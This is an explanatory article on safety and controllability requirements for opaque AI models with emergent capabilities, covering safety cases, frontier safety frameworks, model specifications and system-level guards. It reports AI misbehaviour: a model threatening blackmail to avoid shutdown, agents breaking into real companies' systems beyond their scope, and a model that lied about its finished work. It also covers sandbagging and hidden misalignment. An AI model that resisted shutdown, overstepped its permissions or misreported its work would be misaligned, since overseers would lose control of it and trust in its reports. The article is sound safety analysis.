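# Safety and controllability requirements for black-box AI systems with emergent capabilities

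## What black-box models, emergent capabilities and safety requirements are

A black-box model is an AI model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal computation nobody, including its developers, can translate into reasons. The large language models behind current chatbots and coding assistants are black-box models. They also have emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody deliberately specified and that developers often discover only after training. Both properties complicate ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers first state what a system must and must not do and then check the design against those requirements.

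Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about what to require of black-box models with emergent capabilities. Some would specify a model's behaviour and test for it. Others would put the requirements on the system around the model (its permissions, its monitors and the means of stopping it). Still others would have developers examine the trained model's internals, build models whose reasoning people can read, or provide numerical or mathematical guarantees. The question is most pressing for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time.

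### How training produces a model that nobody can read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers representing the input, such as pieces of words or the pixels of an image, enter a first layer of processing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. Large language models have billions of weights.

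Nobody chooses these weights by hand. Training starts from random values. The developers' software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then computes an error, the loss L, which is small when the token that actually came next had a high probability. For each weight w it works out whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

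w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. The software repeats this step over enormous amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after this stage and from extra computation while the model is in use, and less from size alone.

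Anyone who has a trained model's weights can compute the exact probabilities it will assign for any input, but still cannot give a reason for the result. In an ordinary program, the reason for refusing a request, such as that the account belongs to another customer, is written in a line of code that an engineer can find, question and change. In a trained network the equivalent, if there is one, may be spread across millions of multiplications that also serve other purposes. Training favours whatever arrangement lowers the loss, whether or not people can follow it. Researchers have begun to recover parts of such computations, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".

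In a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to see how an automated decision was made. A company or state may keep the system secret, the code may be open to inspection but unreadable to most people, or the system may be too large and complex even for experts to follow. A law can compel disclosure, and a court or regulator can hire experts, but neither measure helps with a black-box model, which experts cannot follow even with full access to it.

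"Black-box" can also describe an examiner's limited access to a system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as permission to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some of the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input). White-box access covers the weights, all the activations and the ability to train the model further. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should have at least that much.

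A model can be opaque without the examiner's access being restricted, and vice versa. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to a black-box model. A bank may allow outsiders only black-box access to a five-line scoring formula that its own staff understand perfectly. An auditor who gets full access to a frontier model can run much stronger tests, but the model remains a black box to both the auditor and the developer.

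### Two senses of "emergent capability"

In the broad sense, a capability is emergent if it appears as models grow or train further without anyone having specified it. One example comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a language model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, when a user directed it to, the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The UK government's AI Security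 Institute also found an improvement over earlier frontier models in its own evaluations.

It is therefore fairly certain that the ability was new, but less certain that nobody trained for it. In the essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an outside researcher suspects that the improvement came mainly from explicit and serious use of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Outsiders cannot settle the point without Anthropic's training records, which are secret, so they cannot tell whether the word "emergent" applies. Either way, Anthropic's staff established how far the ability went by testing the trained model.

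The narrower sense covers only abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the examples of answering questions in Farsi and doing complex arithmetic, both of which appeared or improved sharply after developers scaled models up. If abilities do arrive this way, a developer who tests a small model may get no warning of what a larger one will do. But researchers dispute how many of the apparent jumps are real and how many come from how a test measures performance.

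### Whether the label is exaggerated

Some critics argue that talk of black boxes makes AI seem more mysterious than it is, which benefits the companies that sell it. Salvaggio's (2025) main example in *The Black Box Myth* is a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The prompt included emails showing that an engineer planned to shut the model down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of the resulting texts, and press reports linked this result to the black box inside such systems. Salvaggio argues that the testers had left the model two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that it continued the story they had set up. In another test, the prompt encouraged boldness in the service of integrity, and the model wrote emails reporting an invented fraud. He attributes both results to statistical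 patterns in language and says the only unknown is how particular correlations arise from the training data.

He also thinks the mystery benefits the industry by helping to sell products and by drawing attention away from the people AI systems harm now and toward hypothetical future systems. In his view, it also conceals decisions that companies could simply disclose, such as the hidden instructions they give a model, its training data and their criteria for choosing that data. Kroll (2018) made a similar academic argument seven years earlier in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, which disputes the view that black-box software threatens to make the logic of important decisions inscrutable.

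A good deal of this is right. Ignorance of a mechanism is no evidence of moral deliberation behind it. Much of what the public cannot see is hidden by secrecy in Burrell's sense. The University of Oxford's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes vendors who invoke trade secrets and resist disclosing how they validated a system or how its errors are distributed, sometimes when public money pays for the system. A regulator can demand that information now, without any scientific advance.

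But Salvaggio accepts that engineers have no precise control over the connections inside a network, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "is speaking accurately" when he says that developers do not understand these inner workings. The safety problem depends on this lack of control and understanding. A model does follow patterns in its data, but knowing this is far from enough to predict how often a given model will do a given harmful thing. Salvaggio's rule of thumb, that what is most frequent in the data is most frequent in the output, also fits badly with the results from Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues tested the model on undiscovered vulnerabilities because it could not have met them in its training text. Safety requirements also do not depend on whether a decision lay behind the blackmail message, since a model with a working email account can send such a message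 in either case.

### Requirements, and how engineers normally meet them

Safety engineers call a situation that can lead to harm a hazard. For a car with automatic braking, one hazard is that the car approaches a pedestrian and the brakes stay off. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do, under stated conditions and with a stated tolerance for failure. Verification is the work of checking that the system meets the requirement. One can write many requirements as a bound:

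P(H | C) ≤ r

The requirement is that the probability of harm H in a single use under conditions C be at most r. The choice of r depends on how severe the harm is and how often people use the system. If r is one in a million and people use the system ten million times a day, the requirement permits an average of ten harms a day. The conditions matter just as much, because the probability is specific to a particular mix of situations, and a system that meets the bound on dry motorways may fail to meet it in snow.

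*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power usually handle safety. The engineers list hazards using systematic methods such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They set requirements to address those hazards, break the requirements down into claims about individual components, design the components to meet them, and verify the result through design checks, test coverage and formal proofs. The breakdown can be numerical. For example, if a car has two independent braking circuits and each fails on one trip in ten thousand, both fail together on about one trip in a hundred million. The engineer can then set a target for each supplier and check each target separately.

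Machine learning was difficult to fit into this procedure well before chatbots. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its drafters assumed that engineers can completely specify the safety requirements of every component. Salay and Czarnecki ask how engineers would specify pedestrian recognition. Rules can only partly define what a pedestrian is, so engineers use machine learning to learn the rest from examples. But a training set can't replace a specification, because it contains a finite number of cases, while a specification covers every case that could arise, of which there may be infinitely many.

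A pedestrian detector at least has one job. With a general-purpose model, every step of the procedure gives way.

To list hazards, an engineer has to know what the system can do. Karnofsky (2025) recounts in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until roughly a decade ago, it was easy to name basic tasks that AI systems could not perform. An analyst could therefore rule out any harms that depended on those tasks. He argues that AI no longer has such stable and well-understood limitations. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's staff addressed this problem for Codex, a model that writes program code, by first evaluating its capabilities and then using the results to inform the hazard analysis. This is sensible, but the list of hazards can be no more complete than the evaluation. CFG points out that evaluators do not know how many abilities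 a model has, so they cannot say how many they have missed.

The conditions C are equally hard to specify. Developers of self-driving cars state an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather for which they designed the car. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes defining one for AI systems generally, and argues that without it the number of possible applications makes evaluating risk "intractable". A company can declare such a domain for a general-purpose model, but users bring the model contracts, medical questions and broken software in any wording they like, and it will usually respond to a request from outside the domain as readily as to one from inside it.

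Engineers also cannot divide the requirement among the model's parts. A network has layers and units, but nobody designed one group of units to keep passwords private and another to write correct code, and the same weights contribute to both. Engineers therefore have no part to which they can assign a failure rate of, say, one in ten thousand, and no grounds for treating two failures as independent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends that the standard permit machine learning only at the level of single components, so that conventionally engineered components can surround it. Developers of AI agents, however, often let one model interpret the request, make the plan and choose each action.

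The remaining option, inspecting the design, proves little. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* found that many of the techniques the standard prescribes assume code written as explicit instructions. The code that runs a language model is written this way, but it doesn't show whether the model will behave carefully or recklessly, because that depends on the weights. Engineers therefore rely on observed behaviour, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. Lee and colleagues observe that many applications rely on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so even a sound test result may no longer apply to the system in use.

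### A coding agent and the word "authorised"

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call other services over a network. Suppose its developer requires that it never act outside the systems its user has authorised. In the notation above, H is an action on an unauthorised system, C is ordinary software work with the credentials the user has supplied, and r is the share of tasks in which the developer will tolerate H. The developer will also want controllability, which is the degree to which people can observe, correct, limit and stop a system while it runs.

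Rules can only partly define what an agent is authorised to do. Users rarely list the systems they permit. Someone who asks the agent to repair a failing website has implicitly allowed it to work on the web server and read the configuration files there. Suppose the agent finds in those files a working password to another team's database, and a change in the database would fix the website. Most people would say that the agent should stop and ask, so being able to reach a system does not make the agent authorised to use it. A list of permitted machines is not enough either, because permission also depends on the action. Coding tasks routinely involve downloading software from a public registry, but hardly any involve publishing software there. Users can also grant access they have no right to give, as when an employee sends the agent into a customer's account.

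The gap has already had consequences. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, and one model recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Verifying compliance is harder still, because whether a command to delete a file breaches the requirement depends on a permission that may exist only in a contract or in the user's head, and a log of the agent's commands does not record it. Testers can build situations in which they set the permissions themselves, and the clear cases are easy to score. But the agent is more likely to overstep in unclear cases, where two competent reviewers may disagree about what it should have done. Reading the weights gives no direct answer, for the reasons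 already described, and the agent's own account of what it thought was permitted is weak evidence. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, a claim based largely on the models' written reasoning. After further experiments, the company concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone.

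## The case for specifying behaviour and testing for it

If neither an agent's weights nor its own account can show that it will respect its permissions, the remaining evidence is its behaviour. Large AI developers base most of their safety requirements on that evidence. They write down what a model must and must not do, test it, and release it if the results are good enough.

Society already relies on behavioural tests for some things it doesn't understand. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although pharmacologists still disagree about how it works, because trials showed that it helps and which doses are poisonous. Aviation authorities license pilots by watching them fly, without examining their brains. Requiring an explanation of every weight before approving an AI model would set a stricter standard than regulators apply in medicine or aviation.

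Harm comes from what a system does, so a behavioural test measures what people care about, whereas an explanation of the mechanism helps only as far as it predicts behaviour. Drug companies have dropped many candidates whose mechanism they thought they understood because the drugs didn't help patients. Testers can also reuse a behavioural test on different kinds of model, and an outside examiner with black-box access can repeat it.

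But drug approval and pilot licensing both involve much more than a final exam. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions and doses, after trials that begin with a few volunteers and expand in stages, and they keep collecting reports of side effects once it is on sale. Pilots log hours under instruction, qualify on particular aircraft and return for checks. Examiners also know enough about people to assume that someone who lands well in a crosswind can read an altimeter. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a new model, and unlike a drug, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

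### From a named harm to a safeguard

In their safety frameworks, developers name a severe harm, set a capability threshold (a level of ability at which they require additional safeguards), evaluate their models against that threshold, and add the safeguards when a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment. This approach suits emergent capabilities because developers can decide in advance how to respond to an ability and keep testing for it, without having to predict when it will appear.

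OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three categories of capability qualified: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, and the company's leadership decides.

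GPT-6 Astra is an example of this chain in use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated it the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without a human directing each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

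Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and also sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

Anthropic has moved furthest from a simple rule that a given threshold triggers a given safeguard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a published roadmap of safety goals and on periodic Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. The think tank GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency when the company introduced this structure in February 2026, but noted that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI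 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's requirements also depend partly on what its rivals do. The company may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

Some thresholds are hard to test for. One that Anthropic uses is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a prospectus that it had met the doubling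 threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the declaration relied on a forecast instead of the evaluation on which the chain is supposed to depend.

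The larger weakness is that a threshold can be set only for an ability that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI also requires a tracked category to be measurable, so a danger for which nobody has a good test cannot become one. In 2025 the company listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the areas it was still researching, along with long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards.

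InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to adopt common thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross one. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A general measure like this could trigger a review even if nobody had named the model's new ability. Reviewers would still have to decide which safeguards to ask for, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

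### Safety cases and their four kinds of argument

A threshold sets when a developer should do more, but not how much is enough. Companies in other industries often address this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

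*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) outlines how such an argument might work for catastrophic risks. The developer first describes the whole system (models, ordinary software and people) and its setting, and replaces "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Next it divides the system into subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that checks its outputs, and argues that each has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome alone. Finally it does the same for interactions between subsystems. The paper gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment window, the period for which the case is valid.

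They distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
- Control: the model might be able to cause the harm if it were unrestricted, but cannot do so under the measures in place, such as monitoring or limited internet access.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm in spite of those measures, but will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances.
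- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the model is safe.

A developer could argue that the coding agent is not skilled enough to break into another company's server, that a firewall stops it from reaching the server, that it reliably asks before going beyond its permissions, or that a trusted AI reviewer has judged it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve, because a more capable model would have the skill to break in and would be harder to control. They rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would scale to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

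An inability argument is the easiest to make with behavioural tests, because it needs no assumption about what the model wants. But it has to be about the right claim. No developer could argue that a coding agent is unable to use a password it finds in a configuration file, since any agent that can edit code can do that. A developer with a modest agent, much weaker than Mythos Preview, could try a narrower top claim: the agent cannot break into a properly secured server for which it has no credentials, whoever is using it and whatever tools they add. Following the structure that Clymer and colleagues set out, the support for that claim would run like this:

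1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists the ways in: exploiting a published flaw, finding a new one, guessing a password, tricking an employee into revealing one.
2. For each way in, the red team designs a proxy task that is easier than the real attack, such as exploiting a published flaw on a server with its defences switched off. An agent that fails the easy task should also fail the hard one.
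3. The agent fails every proxy task, even after the developer has trained it further on demonstrations by human experts.
4. This further training reliably brings out abilities that are there. As evidence, the developer shows that the same procedure restores a skill that it had deliberately trained another copy of the agent to hide.
5. The agent will not acquire the ability during the deployment window, because the developer freezes the weights and repeats the tests whenever it adds a tool.
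6. The red team is about as good as users, and the agent itself, at thinking of ways in. *An undiscovered ability breaks this step.*

Suppose the agent can talk another company's automated help desk into resetting a password. Nobody listed this capability, so nobody designed a proxy task for it. The top claim is then false even though every test result is correct. Running the same tasks ten thousand more times would not reveal the problem.

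All six steps have to hold, so reviewers cannot be more confident in the whole argument than in its weakest step. If they are 95% sure that the red team's list is good enough, there is still a 5% chance that the argument does not support the top claim, and they would need other evidence to reduce the risk to something like 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this step could be hard to justify because, for example, a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding (the software that users build around a model) for every task. They suggest arguing that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or that the developer will monitor them and reassess.

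Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One of them is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which makes the same weak point explicit. The others mix the four types. The claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is about inability, the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely is about trustworthiness, and the claim that mitigations would probably prevent catastrophic harm is about control. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a small step toward deference. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale and that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

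*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. This supports releasing models in stages, as with drug trials, but it also means that the tests before deployment were insufficient in this case.

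### Writing down how a model should behave

To argue that a model is trustworthy, a developer has to say what counts as good behaviour. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. Both are long public documents written in ordinary language, and the companies use them to shape training and to judge the resulting models.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to intent is the foundation, so a model should work out what people mean and value rather than follow instructions literally. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the update, so the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and readers cannot infer from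 it how a given model behaves.

The Model Spec ranks its instructions. Users cannot override root-level rules. They can override user-level principles only explicitly, but can override guidelines by implication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and noticed that OpenAI had moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. This principle matters a great deal for coding agents, whose actions may affect someone else's database. A user can now explicitly tell an agent not to worry about such side effects. Mowshowitz regretted the change but allowed that it might make little practical difference, given what users could already do. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases.

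He describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. A tester can fairly easily score a rule such as "ask before using credentials the user did not supply", but the rule covers only the cases its drafters foresaw. A standard of good character also covers unforeseen cases, which is where emergent capabilities cause trouble, but the tester has to decide what an agent of good character would have done.

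In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well such documents settle hard cases. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a model to trade one legitimate value against another, and gave them to twelve frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each response favoured either value and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers expected models trained on a clear specification to respond alike, so disagreement would point to contradictions or gaps. To test this, they checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the high-disagreement scenarios. Some principles conflicted outright, for example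 when a request fell under both the instruction to assume good intentions and the restrictions on harmful help.

Disagreement between companies' models is weak evidence by itself, because the companies follow different specifications and may want different behaviour. The comparison within OpenAI's models is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues also had three AI models judge whether responses complied with the specification, and the judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). This is a serious problem for stating a tolerance r, because if judges often disagree about whether a response broke the rule, nobody can show that breaches happen less than once in ten thousand tasks. However, the study deliberately looked for hard cases, so it provides little evidence about how often such conflicts come up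 in ordinary use.

### Whether the argument starts too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases for AI begin with the finished model. In established practice, they write, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Engineers do test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but a test is one step in a longer argument. In the AI literature, Feakins et al. argue, a model counts as safe to deploy because its developer tested it and found no problem.

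They add that this undermines the reason for borrowing safety cases at all. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both appeal to the success of safety cases in other industries, but that success doesn't support AI developers' safety cases if they adopt the name without the methods. Feakins and colleagues cite one published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

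Clymer and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training, and they recommended that auditors keep checking a safety case after deployment and revoke certification if it no longer holds. To guard against confirmation bias, they proposed that an independent team present a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

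The comparison with aircraft is also limited because engineers know how, say, a thicker blade changes an engine's behaviour, so they can cite that design decision as evidence. Developers know much less about how training data changes a model's behaviour. They can still make some decisions early. Feakins and colleagues mention changing training methods to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and weighing the risks of an architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. Developers can also check whether training rewarded cheating. Evidence from these decisions and checks is weaker than its aerospace counterpart, but testing the finished model doesn't provide it. Anthropic's Risk Report already uses some of this evidence in its subclaim that the particular training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment.

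On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines for the training process include reviewing the training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and blocking a run if the model recognises tests too often. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

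The guidelines meet the York criticism only partly, because they apply to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, while a through-life safety case would connect every stage. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation when new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of enumerated risks, which is the same problem as with the red team's list. He also wanted OpenAI to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it.

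By November OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also brought in outside assessors to complement its own arguments. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The question about incentives concerns how the model was developed, which Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to address. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to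 give evaluators the same access as employees.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would go ahead with a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

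The scope test closely resembles the requirement on the coding agent, and its result changed what OpenAI did with a valuable product, so behavioural tests can be more than a formality. OpenAI could act on evidence that the model had become more deceptive, without a theory of why. The three tracked categories of the Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem, since none of them covers lying to users about finished work. The tests that mattered here measured what the model tended to do, whereas capability thresholds concern what it is able to do.

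This was a comparatively easy case. The misbehaviour was frequent enough to appear in tests, and Jain described it by comparison with the previous model, so OpenAI did not need to set an absolute failure rate. The company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that behaved well on almost every task but caused a disaster on one in ten million might please users and pass the same tests.

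OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. If the developers use the failed tests to guide that training, passing those tests later will be weaker evidence than the original failure, because the model may have learned to do well on them without becoming more honest elsewhere. The developers would need new tests that the model has not trained on to check whether it had become more honest in general.

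## The case for placing the requirements on the system around the model

Because tests can miss rare disasters, some engineers treat the model as untrusted and require the overall system to prevent its errors from causing harm. They surround the model with simpler parts, such as permission checks, filters and a way to stop it, and demand strong evidence that those parts work.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take their model from aviation. An airliner must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flight hours, and confirming this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers can still confirm it because they understand the design well enough to be confident that it has few or no faults. That confidence also lets them infer more from each test. If they are 95% sure that a system has no faults, n hours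 without a failure let them expect about 10n more failure-free hours. Without any knowledge of the design, they would have only an even chance of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible at present for machine learning. But engineers can understand a permission check of a few hundred lines, so the safety of the whole system should depend on the check.

The dependability perspective seeks assurance in the system around the model, while the trustworthiness perspective seeks it in the model itself, through careful training and testing. Most real systems combine the two, which differ in how much the safety argument relies on the model behaving well. Under the dependability perspective, a wrong action by the model is an error that a guard should catch before the system fails. If the guard itself uses some AI, a simpler guard monitors it, and so on down to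 conventionally engineered parts. Engineers have long used similar methods to put commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems.

Requirements on the system around the model can guard against emergent capabilities that nobody has thought of. One undiscovered ability, talking a help desk into resetting a password, was enough to defeat the argument in the coding agent's safety case. An agent with no way to contact the help desk can't use that ability.

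A guard has to detect an error to stop it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard must locate other vehicles and usually needs machine learning to do so. They also warn that many of the worst accidents happen when components that all work as intended interact in ways nobody foresaw. A guard is another component that can fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest of the system.

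Organisations already apply the same reasoning to people. A bank can't read a cashier's mind, so it limits what the cashier can pay out, requires a second signature for large sums and audits the accounts. On this view AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, and the people and organisations that use it can keep control of it, although supervising it will take up more and more of their work. Regulators can add limits for a whole industry. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010. American regulators afterwards introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and they didn't have to understand the trading programs to do so.

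Human supervisors have limited attention, though. Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals, it missed about two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. The doctors still made the decisions, which limited the damage, but the false alerts used up the attention they needed to supervise the tool.

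### What controllability standards ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have written a voluntary specification for this kind of outside control, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, but never the AI system itself. The system must make its state visible to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. ISO and IEC note that controllability can matter for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour, such as black-box models.

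The specification counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who cannot tell what an agent is doing should treat the situation as unsafe even if nothing has gone wrong. A system is out of control when it cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, which can result from a lost connection or a security problem. The specification also covers the transfer of control, in which one controller releases the system's control points (its switches and other places where a controller can act) and another takes them over. For example, an engineer who takes over from a coding agent halfway through moving a database has to know which steps the agent has finished, or the handover may do damage.

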